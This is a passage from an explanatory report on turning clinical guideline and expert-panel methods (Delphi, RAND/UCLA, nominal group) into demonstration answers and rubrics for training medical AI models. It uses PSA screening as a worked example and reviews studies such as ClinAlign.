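This doesn't show who is right. Surgeons may overrate their own operation, or they may know better than a GP how well it works. Either way, the choice of panel members partly determines the answer. A panel of urologists would probably rate PSA screening more favourably than a panel of GPs, so a developer should decide the mix of specialties before seeing anyone's opinion. Hutchings and Raine prefer mixed panels because they take more views into account. They found no clear pattern in how panels from different countries differ.

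Company sponsorship may also affect the advice. *Creating Sound Clinical Consensus Statements*, a guide from the American Medical Writers Association, cites a study of consensus statements in cancer journals. Experts often write such statements when the evidence is too limited for a full guideline. In one journal, 64% of the statements endorsed a product made by the company that sponsored them. This figure covers only one journal, and it can't show that sponsorship changed the advice, because companies may prefer to sponsor statements about products that already have good evidence. It is still a good reason to find out who paid for a statement before turning it into a training answer.

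### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method around 1950 to make better forecasts. The organisers send a questionnaire to a group of experts, then send it again with a summary of everyone's answers, and each expert can keep or change their own. The organisers stop when the answers settle, when enough experts agree, or after a fixed number of rounds. The answers are anonymous. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) credits the method with limiting groupthink and the influence of dominant personalities.

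The organisers also have to decide how much agreement is enough. Al Barajraji, Barrit and colleagues (2025), in *Spine endoscopic surgery establishment for disc disease (Neurocore-SENSED)*, asked 77 spine surgeons what researchers should report when they study endoscopic surgery for disc disease. The panel considered 183 items over three online rounds, under these rules:

| Support for an item | What happens |
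|---|---|
| 75% or more | The item goes in, with "strong agreement" |
| 50% to 75% | The surgeons vote again, and 66% is enough for "moderate agreement" |
| Below 50% | The item stays out |

The surgeons agreed on 99 items, 82 of them strongly. Al Barajraji and colleagues chose these cut-offs because they are typical of Delphi studies, which makes results easier to compare, but 75% agreement doesn't show that the panel is right. Under these rules, if the same 70% of the surgeons support an item in two consecutive rounds, it fails in the first and passes in the second, although nobody has changed their mind.

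Small differences near a cut-off can also look more important than they are. Injury to a blood vessel got onto the list of complications to report with 67% of the vote, while surgery at the wrong site stayed off it with 64%. If 58 surgeons voted, that is a difference of two votes. The roughly one third who didn't vote to include wrong-site surgery probably still care whether a colleague operates on the wrong part of the spine. They may have thought it too rare to include, or assumed that hospitals record it elsewhere, but we can't tell which from the percentage.

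Only 58 of the 77 surgeons completed all three rounds. Dropout alone can create agreement if the people who disagree are the ones who leave. Suppose 54 of the 77 (70%) had supported an item at first. If all 19 who left had opposed it, support among the remaining 58 would be 93%. This is the extreme case, but a developer who runs a Delphi should compare the first answers of those who stayed and those who left.

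All the panel members were surgeons, which Al Barajraji and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The published record is also incomplete. *Discrepancies between the reported item counts and the appendices of the Neurocore-SENSED consensus* (İyigün, 2026) found 98 agreed items in the appendices instead of the reported 99, and 17 rejected items missing. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the surgeons rejected an unlisted item or never considered it.

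### The nominal group technique

In the nominal group technique, the experts meet, and each first writes down their ideas without discussing them. The moderator then goes round the table, taking one idea from each person at a time until every idea is listed. Because everyone writes before anyone speaks, a quiet member's idea reaches the list even if a louder colleague would have talked over it. The group then discusses each idea, and the members rank or rate the ideas individually. For guidelines, organisers often supply the list themselves and have the members rate its items before and after the meeting.

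This suits a developer who doesn't yet know what a good answer should cover. For the PSA question, a GP might write "ask about family history" and a patient might write "explain what a biopsy is like".

### The RAND/UCLA method

RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed their appropriateness method in the 1980s to find out how often patients had procedures they didn't need. Trials rarely cover every kind of patient a doctor sees, so the method uses a panel's judgement to extend the evidence to particular cases.

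The organisers first review the research and send it to every panel member. Clinicians who know the procedure write a list of patient scenarios. These lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to over 3,000 for cataract surgery. For PSA testing, one scenario might be a 58-year-old man with no symptoms and no family history, whose hospital offers MRI scans.

Panel members rate each scenario at home from 1 to 9. A 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 can mean either that harms and benefits are about equal or that the member can't judge. This is a problem for anyone using the ratings to write a training answer, because "it's a close call" and "I don't know" are different advice. Members must ignore cost and assume an average patient, doctor and hospital.

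They then meet for a day or two. Each member has a sheet with their own ratings and the spread of everyone else's, and the moderator concentrates on the scenarios they disagreed on. Sometimes they find they were picturing different patients. One heart panel had a single category for patients whose stress test was negative or inconclusive, and split it in two when the members realised they would treat the two groups differently. The disputes over missing context in HealthBench might have been resolved the same way if the physicians had been able to rewrite the cases. After the discussion, each member rates every scenario again individually.

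The result depends on the median (middle) rating and on whether the panel disagrees. A panel of nine is usually said to disagree if at least three members choose 1–3 and at least three choose 7–9. A procedure is "appropriate" if the median is 7–9 without disagreement, "inappropriate" if it is 1–3 without disagreement, and "uncertain" otherwise.

A newer test works for panels of any size. The organisers take the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, and find disagreement if it is larger than

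2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from 5 to the midpoint of the two percentiles).

The limit is lower when the ratings centre on 5, because even a fairly narrow spread there has some doctors leaning towards the procedure and others leaning against it. Suppose two panels of nine doctors rate PSA testing for the 58-year-old:

| | Panel that agrees | Panel that disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 |
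| Median | 7 | 7 |
| Ratings of 1–3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ratings of 7–9 | 7 | 5 |
| 30th and 70th percentiles | 7.0 and 8.0 | 3.8 and 7.6 |
| Range | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Limit | 2.35 + 1.5 × 2.5 = 6.1 | 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 3.4 |
| Result | Appropriate | Uncertain |

Most doctors in each panel chose 7 or more, so a majority vote would have approved the test both times. Under the RAND/UCLA rules, the three doctors who think it does more harm than good are enough to change the result to "uncertain".

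The two tests for disagreement occasionally give different results. Fitch and colleagues describe a panel of 12 in which eight members rated a procedure 1–3 and four rated it 7 or 8. This counts as disagreement under the older test but not under the newer one, so the newer test classifies the procedure as "inappropriate" even though a third of the panel thinks the benefits clearly outweigh the harms. Fitch and colleagues find the newer result more logical. A developer who wants answers to mention serious minority views may prefer the older test.

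"Appropriate" means that a procedure's benefits outweigh its harms by enough to make it worth doing. Panels use another round of ratings, for "necessity", to decide whether a doctor would be wrong not to offer it. If the panel called a PSA test appropriate, the training answer could describe it to the man as a reasonable choice, but shouldn't tell him that he needs it.

### Would another panel agree?

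Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested this kind of method by running it several times in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*. Three panels of nine experts rated the same scenarios for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. Another three panels rated scenarios for hysterectomy. The researchers drew the members at random from lists of nominated experts, keeping the same mix of specialties in each panel.

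| Judgement | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure is inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Heart procedure is necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

The heart panels agreed 94–96% of the time, but a kappa of 0.52 implies that they would have agreed about 90% of the time by chance, presumably because they called few scenarios inappropriate. They agreed much more closely on which procedures were necessary.

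Fitch and colleagues suspect that panels are more reliable when they have good evidence to work from, as the heart panels did. That is plausible, but comparing two procedures can't settle it. Their kappas for inappropriate use are almost identical, and nobody rated whether hysterectomies were necessary.

Shekelle and colleagues also applied each panel's ratings to real patients. The share of procedures classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, meaning one panel's share was twice another's. They concluded that the method may be useful for comparing groups of patients but should not by itself direct the care of individuals. *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) sounds more positive, but it also concerns measuring overuse and underuse. A chatbot advises individuals, so a developer should take Shekelle and colleagues' warning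 seriously.

Some of this variation comes from chance in who is selected for the panel. Suppose a third of a profession would rate a procedure 1–3 and everyone else would rate it 7–9. If we pick nine members at random and they don't influence each other, the panel will record disagreement about 61% of the time. But about 38% of panels will include no more than two opponents and will call the procedure appropriate. Two panels could therefore publish different results without either making a mistake.

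Online panels haven't done better. In *Conducting Online Expert Panels*, Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011) divided 119 specialists among four panels to decide which of 11 features define "continuous quality improvement", a common but vague term in healthcare management. The members rated the features, discussed them anonymously online, and rated them again, though only 66% took part in every phase (from 48% in one small panel to 80% in a large one). Disagreement within the panels decreased on 36 of 43 judgements, but the four panels agreed on only 5 of the 11 features, with a kappa of 0.36. So a developer who sees opinions converge within one panel can't assume that another panel would reach the same answer.

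The meeting may matter less than you would expect from its cost. When researchers compared conventional panels with panels that did all their rating by post, the two kinds agreed about as well as repeated conventional panels agree with each other, with kappas between 0.57 and 0.76.

### Argument or conformity?

Panel members can change their ratings for good or bad reasons. A doctor has a good reason if she hears about a trial she had missed or realises that her colleagues are picturing a sicker patient. If she moves from 3 to 6 only because everyone else chose 7, she is conforming, and the panel loses a dissenting opinion without learning anything. Her final rating alone doesn't show why she changed it.

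The hospital falls panel shows how hard it is to tell which has happened. Support for using bed rails to prevent falls dropped from 54% of members in the first round to 8% in the second. Between the rounds, Morris and colleagues sent the members the group's ratings, some anonymous comments and the best available evidence. They also clarified the wording of disputed statements and changed the scale from importance to agreement. One member commented that guidelines recommend against bed rails for this purpose, which is a good reason to change one's mind. But members who supported bed rails could also see that almost half the group did not share their view, and any of these changes could have contributed to the drop in support.

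Some supporters may have left between rounds. The published percentages suggest that about 35 people voted in the first round and 25 in the second, since every second-round figure is a multiple of 4%. Support would then have fallen from 19 people to 2. Even if all ten people who left had supported bed rails, at least seven supporters who stayed must have changed their ratings.

Morris and colleagues held the last round as an online meeting, where members voted by raising electronic hands. A new statement about reviewing patients' medication passed with 96% support, although members had not voted on it in private first. The statement may well be good advice, but the 96% is weaker evidence of what members think than the same figure from an anonymous round would be.

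In one of Khodyakov and colleagues' online panels, members discussed whether using evidence is an essential feature of quality improvement. Four of the seven people who commented doubted it, mostly because good evidence often doesn't exist, though one of the four wrote only that they agreed with two others. Yet support for the feature rose from 55% to 72%, so the panel did not simply follow the majority of the comments. Perhaps the minority had the better argument, or people followed the group's ratings, which already leaned slightly toward support. A developer could find out which by showing some members only the ratings and others only the reasons.

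Organisers can reduce the pressure to conform. RAND/UCLA moderators don't ask the panel to reach a consensus, and Fitch and colleagues advise them not to ask a lone dissenter why his rating differed. By contrast, the US National Institutes of Health's consensus conferences did not end until the participants had agreed on a written statement. Fitch and colleagues believe that a good moderator can largely control bias in a face-to-face meeting, but dominant people swayed the others when the sleep technologists met in person.

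### Are panels right when they agree?

A panel's consensus records its members' opinions but does not test whether those opinions are correct. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the spinal surgery Delphi. Some researchers have therefore compared panels' conclusions with the research evidence.

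In *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement within clinical guideline development groups*, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005) set up 16 groups of English GPs and mental health professionals. The groups rated four treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy and antidepressants, for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. They differed in whether they received a systematic review of the research, whether they contained only GPs, and whether they assumed realistic or ideal resources. None of these differences significantly affected how much the members disagreed. Hutchings and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, though 16 groups may be too few to detect a modest effect.

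A separate analysis of the experiment found that the groups' ratings matched the research evidence in only 51% of 192 scenarios. A match was more likely if the group had received the research review, or if the evidence fitted what clinicians already believed. GP-only groups matched the evidence more often than mixed ones, so including more specialties broadens the range of views but may not make the result more accurate.

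A more encouraging test comes from surgery to clear the carotid arteries in the neck. When a RAND/UCLA panel rated this operation in 1984, only one randomised trial existed. Six more followed over the next 14 years. According to Fitch and colleagues, the trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none. Those scenarios covered about 30% of the operations surgeons were performing, so most of the panel's advice remained untested, but this is a good record for a panel with so little evidence.

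### What a panel adds to a vote

A panel can rewrite a badly written question, which annotators can't do by voting. Panel members also start from the same research, and they can return "uncertain" as a result when a vote would have to pick a winner. If they rate a whole set of related cases, the organisers can check the ratings for contradictions. The organisers of a Spanish heart panel found 90 possible contradictions among about 2,000 scenarios, mostly in borderline cases where a small change in one or two members' ratings would have changed the result. The panel met again and corrected some of them, which annotators who each label a separate batch of answers have no chance to do.

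Neither a vote nor a discussion will expose a mistaken belief that every member shares, and the results from the 16 English groups suggest that a research review only partly solves this. A panel also can't settle a question of values for people who aren't on it. Before using a panel's conclusion as a training answer, a developer should compare it with the research and ask for a written reason wherever the two conflict.

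## How could a guideline process be turned into one for writing demonstrations?

A guideline panel writes recommendations for doctors to apply, but a developer needs finished answers to particular people's questions. Researchers have published most of the steps in between, though mainly for grading a model's answers. These steps fit together well, except that some researchers want to give more points to criteria with better evidence, which can favour a bad answer over a good one. It is safer for the writer to match the confidence of the wording to the certainty of the evidence.

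### A roadmap from 2025

The most direct proposal comes from Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*. They object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion, which can build one doctor's habits or one region's practice into the scores. They think the problem is worst in low- and middle-income countries, where local guidelines may not match the rubrics. They would tie the reward used in training to clinical practice guidelines, in four parts:

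| Part | What it would do | What a developer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-to-guideline linkage | Link each criterion to a version-controlled guideline that includes systematic reviews and GRADE ratings | Which guideline to use when two conflict |
| Evidence-weighted scoring | Give criteria with better evidence more weight | The weights, and how to treat good advice that nobody has tested in a trial |
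| Contextual override | Let local circumstances change what counts as a good answer | Who can override a guideline, and on what grounds |
| Delayed outcome feedback | Adjust the reward later, using what happened to patients | Where to get the data, and how long to wait |

The paper's abstract presents these parts as a roadmap and does not settle the decisions in the last column. The proposal is about rewards rather than demonstrations, but a link from a criterion to a guideline is just as useful to someone writing an answer.

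Evidence weighting and the override can work against each other. Mutisya and colleagues want models to do better in poorer countries, but researchers run fewer trials there. Recommendations for those countries will often depend on indirect evidence, so evidence weighting would reduce their influence and the override would have to compensate.

Outcome feedback would help most when results come quickly, such as whether an infection cleared up. The full benefit of PSA testing takes about two decades to appear, and by then the advice will probably have changed again.

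### Choosing questions and finding the evidence

Nobody seems to have published a complete procedure for writing demonstrations from guidelines. The procedure below combines published parts, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

The developer starts with questions that people really ask and ranks them by how common they are, how much harm a bad answer could do and how much doctors disagree. The PSA question is common and disputed enough to justify a panel, while one competent writer can explain that metoprolol is a beta-blocker.

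Existing guidelines can save a lot of this work. Kaul and Khurshid used a language model, with some manual checks, to compare the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with guidelines. After they set aside 150 criteria that weren't clinical, such as those about formatting, 881 of the remaining 985 (89%) had support in a guideline. The guidelines didn't cover 67, contradicted 28, and recorded a lack of evidence or consensus on 9. On these figures, a panel would have to settle only about one clinical criterion in ten.

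The true share is probably higher, because a criterion can match one guideline and conflict with another. A checker would count "Recommends a PSA test every two years" as supported after reading the American Cancer Society's guideline, but as contradicted after reading the British committee's advice. So the developer should look for guidelines from at least two bodies before treating a question as settled.

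The developer also needs to check that a guideline applies to the person asking. For their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues compared each case with the guideline's population, age range, symptoms, medical history, test method and country, rather than accepting a citation alone. They prioritized current evidence-based guidelines over consensus statements and textbooks.

If no usable guideline exists, the developer has to commission a review. Language models can do part of this. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system in which they help to frame the question, find and screen studies, extract the data, rate certainty with GRADE and draft recommendations. The system calls in experts when the extracted data are inconsistent or the certainty ratings diverge. Experts should also check a sample of the results that were not flagged, in case the models made the same mistake.

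### Agreeing on content, then writing

The panel then agrees on what the answer should contain and leaves the wording to the writers. It would produce a short content sheet listing the facts to include, the claims to avoid, and the details about the person that would change the advice. Members rate each item before and after a discussion, as on a guideline panel. If they also had to agree on phrasing, they could easily spend the whole meeting on it, and doctors often disagree about style.

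Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, used a similar sequence to build a checklist for bias in studies of medical chatbots. Nineteen panellists, including two patients, rated possible sources of bias without seeing each other's votes. Sixteen people then met online and discussed each item until the vote was unanimous. Four doctors who had not been at the meeting tried the checklist on 16 published studies, with two doctors per study. Using the final version, they agreed on 86% of judgements (kappa 0.70). They agreed on only 69% of judgements about how a study had selected the chatbot's answers, so that part probably needs clearer instructions.

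The trial by outsiders is worth copying, but the unanimity rule isn't, at least for disputed questions. A member who thinks the PSA answer is wrong should be able to record their disagreement without holding up the meeting.

Writers next turn each content sheet into several answers for different people. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) show how to find the cases that need separate answers. They used a language model to convert the treatment sections of BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, into decision trees that branch on facts about the patient that change the treatment. For atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), one path is for an unstable patient who needs an electric shock, and another is for a stable outpatient who needs drugs to control the heart rate and prevent clots. The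 model then wrote two to four patient scenarios for each path, including borderline and atypical ones.

For PSA testing, the branches would include a 45-year-old Black man, a man with a BRCA2 variant, a 72-year-old man, and a man who already has symptoms. The developer should also vary the writers and the length of the answers, so that the model learns the agreed content rather than one person's habits.

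Answers can also branch by country. Bergamaschi and colleagues made 731 scenarios from 82 topics on which the US and International editions of BMJ Best Practice differ, with separate criteria for each edition. This is one practical form of the contextual override that Mutisya and colleagues want. It's also easy to audit, because each local answer has its own source and no annotator has to decide case by case when to depart from the guideline.

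### Checking and storing

People who were not on the panel then check each answer against the content sheet. They mark each item as present, missing or contradicted, and don't vote on whether they like the answer. Panel members check their own work poorly because they know what they meant and can read it into a vague sentence.

A mistake at this stage can be dangerous. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that wrote grading criteria for a neurologist's question about preventing strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation. One criterion called for patients switching from warfarin to a newer anticoagulant to take both for a while. Guidelines recommend that most of these patients switch directly, because taking two blood thinners at once can cause serious bleeding. Training on that criterion would reward a model for harmful advice. The example is meant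 to show that further rounds of the method can correct such errors, but a doctor who checks the criterion against the guideline should catch this one immediately.

The developer stores each answer with a record of where it came from. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards* (2026) provides a simple version, listing guideline evidence and a rationale for each of 39 reference answers about how urgently a patient needs care. Zhao and colleagues' more detailed records can include the issuing organisation, the version, the exact passage, the population it covers and any threshold or unit. A record for a demonstration should also include the panel's votes, the dissenters' reasons and an expiry date.

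Zhao and colleagues store the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation as separate fields, and the PSA case shows why that matters. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) converts several grading systems to a single scale of evidence, on which the US Preventive Services Task Force's grade C becomes "low". But according to The ASCO Post, the Task Force gave PSA testing a C because it found, with moderate certainty, that the net benefit is small. A writer who relied on the single scale would wrongly tell the man that the evidence is weak.

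Demonstrations need to expire fairly soon. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the US editions of BMJ Best Practice from December 2025 and September 2026, and built scenarios from updated guidance on 140 of the 354 US topics, so about 40% changed in nine months. Many of those changes wouldn't affect a particular answer, but developers should probably check each answer at least once a year, and sooner if any linked guideline is revised.

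### From recommendation to answer

The type of recommendation determines the form of the answer:

| What the panel finds | What the answer should do | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| A strong recommendation | Advise plainly and give the main reason | "Call an ambulance now." |
| A conditional recommendation | Give the options and their likely results, then ask about preferences | "Most people choose A, but B makes sense if you want to avoid surgery." |
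| Guidelines in conflict | Say that they conflict, explain why, and help the person decide | "Expert groups disagree, mainly about how to weigh the harms." |
| No adequate evidence | Say so, and give a safe next step | "Nobody has studied this properly. Until you've spoken to your pharmacist, don't combine them." |

A question can fall into two rows. The PSA question involves conflicting guidelines, and the right choice also depends on the man's preferences, so a good answer has to cover both. A strong recommendation can also rest on weak evidence, in which case the answer should still give the advice plainly but shouldn't claim that "studies prove" it.

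### The PSA answer and its record

The 58-year-old man has not said where he lives. A finished demonstration might read:

> Expert groups disagree about this, so the decision depends partly on what matters to you. The American Cancer Society recommends a PSA test every two years at your age. Another US panel leaves the choice to each man. The UK's screening committee advises against inviting all men for testing, though men there can still ask their GP for a test. For every 1,000 men offered regular tests, about 2 fewer will probably die of prostate cancer over the next 23 years. About 36 more will probably be told they have it, including some whose cancer would never have caused trouble. Doctors can monitor many of these cancers, but men who have surgery or radiotherapy often get lasting erection problems, and some leak urine. A test makes sense if you would accept those risks for a small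 chance of avoiding a death from cancer, but it is also reasonable not to have one if you wouldn't. Are you Black, or has a close relative had prostate, breast or ovarian cancer? If so, the advice may be different. If you have trouble passing urine, you should see a doctor about that, whatever you decide about screening.

The word "probably" reflects the moderate certainty of the two estimates it goes with. The side effects come from the British committee's figures.

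The record for this answer might look like this. The votes and the dissents are invented, since no panel has met.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should a healthy man of 58 have a PSA test? Country and risk factors not given |
| Type | Guidelines in conflict; depends on preferences |
| Sources | American Cancer Society, November 2026; UK NSC, March 2026; US Preventive Services Task Force, May 2018; Cochrane review, May 2026 |
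| Certainty | Moderate for deaths from prostate cancer and for extra diagnoses; side effects of treatment not rated |
| Strength | For regular testing (American Cancer Society); individual choice (Task Force); against a programme for all men (UK NSC) |
| Vote | 9 of 11 accept "either choice is reasonable" |
| Dissent | One member would recommend the test, because MRI and monitoring now limit the harm. One would put the harms first, because men tend to overestimate the benefit |
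| Facts that change the answer | Black ethnicity, family history, BRCA2 variant, symptoms, age under 50 or over 69 |
| Expires | December 2027, or when any of the sources changes |

The dissent field would have a real disagreement to record here. For nearly 30 years, the American Cancer Society had advised men to weigh up the test with a clinician, according to The Cancer Letter's *ACS strengthens recommendation for prostate cancer screening* (2026). The article's subtitle warns that many people will hear the endorsement and ignore its limitations. The argument was still going on in December, when the same publication released a podcast, *Otis Brawley and Ruth Etzioni debate new ACS prostate cancer screening guidelines* (2026). A demonstration that told the man only "every two years" would also ignore the endorsement's limitations.

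The dates in the record also matter, because a correct demonstration can become outdated. The Task Force's advice was last reviewed in May 2018, according to ODPHP's *Prostate Cancer*, a US government page. The Task Force then estimated that screening prevented about 1.3 deaths per 1,000 men over 13 years, according to CancerNetwork's *USPSTF Recommends That PSA Screening Be an Individual Decision*. A demonstration written at that time would have been correct, but it would now understate the long-term benefit.

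The same content sheet also produces rubric criteria, for example:

| Criterion | Points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| States that regular testing prevents a small number of deaths from prostate cancer | +6 | Cochrane review |
| Explains that testing can find cancers that would never have caused harm | +6 | Cochrane review; UK NSC |
| Tells the man to have the test, or not to, without mentioning that expert groups disagree | −8 | All three guideline bodies |

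A doctor who favours the test and one who opposes it could both accept the third criterion. It replaces the earlier criterion, "recommends regular testing", on which they would have disagreed.

Compare a man of the same age who writes that he has had crushing chest pain for 20 minutes and that it is spreading to his left arm:

> Call an ambulance now. This could be a heart attack, and fast treatment could save your life. Don't drive yourself to hospital. Tell the call handler what medicines you take and whether you are allergic to aspirin, because they may ask you to chew one while you wait.

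This answer has no options, statistics or questions about preferences, and adding them would waste his time. A model trained only on answers like the PSA one might learn to discuss both sides of everything, so the developer also needs plenty of plain answers in the training set.

### Should better evidence earn more points?

Mutisya and colleagues' evidence-weighted scoring is easy to add to the HealthBench formula. The developer multiplies the points for each criterion by a weight that depends on the certainty of its evidence:

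score = sum of (weight × points) for criteria met ÷ sum of (weight × points) for all positive criteria.

Suppose the weights are 1 for high certainty, 0.75 for moderate, 0.5 for low and 0.25 for very low. A rubric for the PSA question has three criteria worth 6 points each. The first two, that testing reduces deaths from prostate cancer and that it increases diagnoses, have moderate-certainty evidence, so each is worth 4.5 points after weighting. The third, that testing may reduce deaths from any cause, has low-certainty evidence, so it is worth 3 points.

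| Answer mentions | Ordinary score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prostate cancer deaths; more diagnoses | 12/18 = 0.67 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Fewer prostate cancer deaths; fewer deaths from any cause | 12/18 = 0.67 | 7.5/12 = 0.63 |

The weighting works well here. The two answers tie on the ordinary score, but the one that sticks to the better-supported facts does better on the weighted score.

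The man with chest pain is a harder test. No trial has randomly assigned people with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance or stay at home, and none should, so a strict reviewer might rate the direct evidence for calling as very low. But large trials have tested aspirin for treating heart attacks and statins for preventing them. Suppose the rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for mentioning aspirin and 3 for explaining that statins prevent later heart attacks. After weighting, these are worth 2.5, 5 and 3 points.

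| Answer | Ordinary score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance, and nothing else | 10/18 = 0.56 | 2.5/10.5 = 0.24 |
| Covers aspirin and statins, but not the ambulance | 8/18 = 0.44 | 8/10.5 = 0.76 |

The weighted score is much higher for the answer that could kill him. It would still be higher, at 0.52 to 0.48, if the strict reviewer raised the ambulance's rating to moderate. One could argue for that rating because good trials show that fast treatment of heart attacks saves lives, which indirectly supports calling an ambulance. An answer that covered all three points would score 1 with either rating, so the model could learn to include everything, but the penalty for leaving out the ambulance would be much too small.

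*Med-R³* (2025) already uses something close to this. Its training reward includes a score for the quality of the documents a model retrieves, based on a ranking with systematic reviews at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. That ranking is reasonable for questions about whether a drug works, but when someone asks what to do about chest pain, the most useful document may be emergency advice based largely on expert opinion.

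Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by setting points according to clinical importance and the harm an error could do. They use the certainty of the evidence only for the wording. They also give an answer no points at all if it makes any error on a list of safety-critical ones:

score = 0 if the answer makes a safety-critical error; otherwise, points earned ÷ points available.

If the list included "does not tell a person with heart attack symptoms to call an ambulance", the second answer would score 0.

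This rule suits a benchmark better than it suits training. Reinforcement learning works by comparing answers, and if every answer the model tries scores 0, there is no way to tell which was closest to being right. A developer could keep the list very short, or subtract a large penalty without cutting the score off at zero. Either would be safer than weighting by evidence. Evidence weights make most sense for claims about how well a treatment works, where a weak study could mislead a reader, and not for advice on emergencies.

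Demonstrations don't have this problem, because supervised fine-tuning normally doesn't assign points to individual pieces of advice. The certainty of the evidence affects the model only through the writer's wording.

### Agreed principles or agreed answers?

A panel could also write general principles and leave the answers to individual writers or to a model. HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria come close to this, since each describes good behaviour in many conversations. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decisions about hospital patients, reuses them by instructing a model to write each rubric with any of the 34 that fit and to add new criteria for the case.

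Writing principles takes much less work than writing individual answers. "If expert groups disagree, say so and explain why" covers thousands of questions and remains valid when a guideline changes. Doctors also agree on principles more easily, but partly because they can accept the same wording and apply it differently, as HealthBench's physicians did with the 34 criteria. Every doctor in the PSA dispute would probably support "Recommend a test if its benefits outweigh its harms", but that wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

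A principle also can't supply facts. A writer who has never heard of the British committee's decision won't know that the principle about disagreement applies to PSA testing. Agreed answers contain the facts and show how the panel wants a principle applied, but the panel has to write an answer for each question and keep it up to date.

Principles seem better for behaviour that is the same across many questions, such as asking for missing information or sending people to emergency care. Agreed answers are better where the facts are disputed or a mistake would be serious. To find out where principles are enough, a developer can give them, without the content sheets, to a separate group of writers and ask them to answer questions the panel has already settled. If the new answers contain what the panel agreed on, similar questions probably don't need a panel.

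## What happened when models were trained or tested on guideline-based targets?

Models improved on medical benchmarks, often by a lot, when developers rewarded them for meeting criteria that doctors had helped write. But none of the training studies below compared a panel's agreed answers with individual experts' answers, so they can't show whether a guideline process is worth its cost. In studies that tested models without training them, the models could state what guidelines recommend but often failed to apply it to a particular patient.

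### Imitating written answers

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first ran a pilot that comes close to a direct test of demonstrations. They randomly split HealthBench into 3,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions. GPT-5.1 wrote three answers to each training question, using the physicians' criteria, another model's draft and a clinician's ideal answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to imitate these 9,000 answers.

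The model's score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, with nearly all of the gain coming in the first pass through the data. Its score on the test questions fluctuated without lasting improvement. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised the rubrics and that plain supervised fine-tuning does not generalise reliably.

This result is discouraging for anyone who plans to write demonstrations, but the pilot was narrow. It used one small model, and GPT-5.1 wrote each answer to satisfy criteria for that question. A model that learns to mention a drug interaction in one conversation may do no better in the next. Demonstrations that repeat a few habits across many questions, such as asking for missing facts, might carry over better. Google's 40 clinician-written answers improved Med-PaLM on new questions, though Med-PaLM was a far larger model and Google trained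 only a short prefix.

### What doctors' revisions added

For their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues collected 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two answers. Three physicians independently chose the better answer to each question. All three agreed on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest (kappa = 0.47).

GPT-5.1 was then told which answer most of the physicians had preferred for each question, and it drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician suggested changes and another audited them, and these steps were repeated until both accepted the rubric. Three-quarters of the rubrics were accepted in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

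Lyu and colleagues also worked with physicians to condense recurring patterns in the rubrics into 119 general principles. They sorted the principles by the urgency of the question, how much information is missing, whether the user is a health professional, and the type of task. For a new question, GPT-5.1 selects the principles that fit (about 23 on average) and turns them into a rubric, with no physician involved.

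Copies of the same small model were trained by reinforcement learning, each with a different kind of rubric as the reward. HealthBench Hard contains the more difficult HealthBench conversations. The last column shows results on LLMEval-Med, a separate medical benchmark.

| Rubric used as the reward | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 |
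| GPT-5.1's draft | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 |
| Draft revised by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 |
| Built from the principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 80.7 |
| Built from the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 87.2 |

Training on the draft rubrics added 16 points on HealthBench Hard, and the physicians' revisions added another 1.7. On HealthBench as a whole, the drafts added 6.3 points and the revisions another 4.1. Lyu and colleagues credit the physicians with making safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the model trained on the revised rubrics scored lower on safety and ethics than the one trained on the drafts. They report no margins of error for their main results, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

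GPT-5.1 already had the physicians' majority preference when it wrote the drafts, so the drafts don't show what a model could do without physicians. The comparison measures what revision adds after physicians have voted, not the value of the vote itself.

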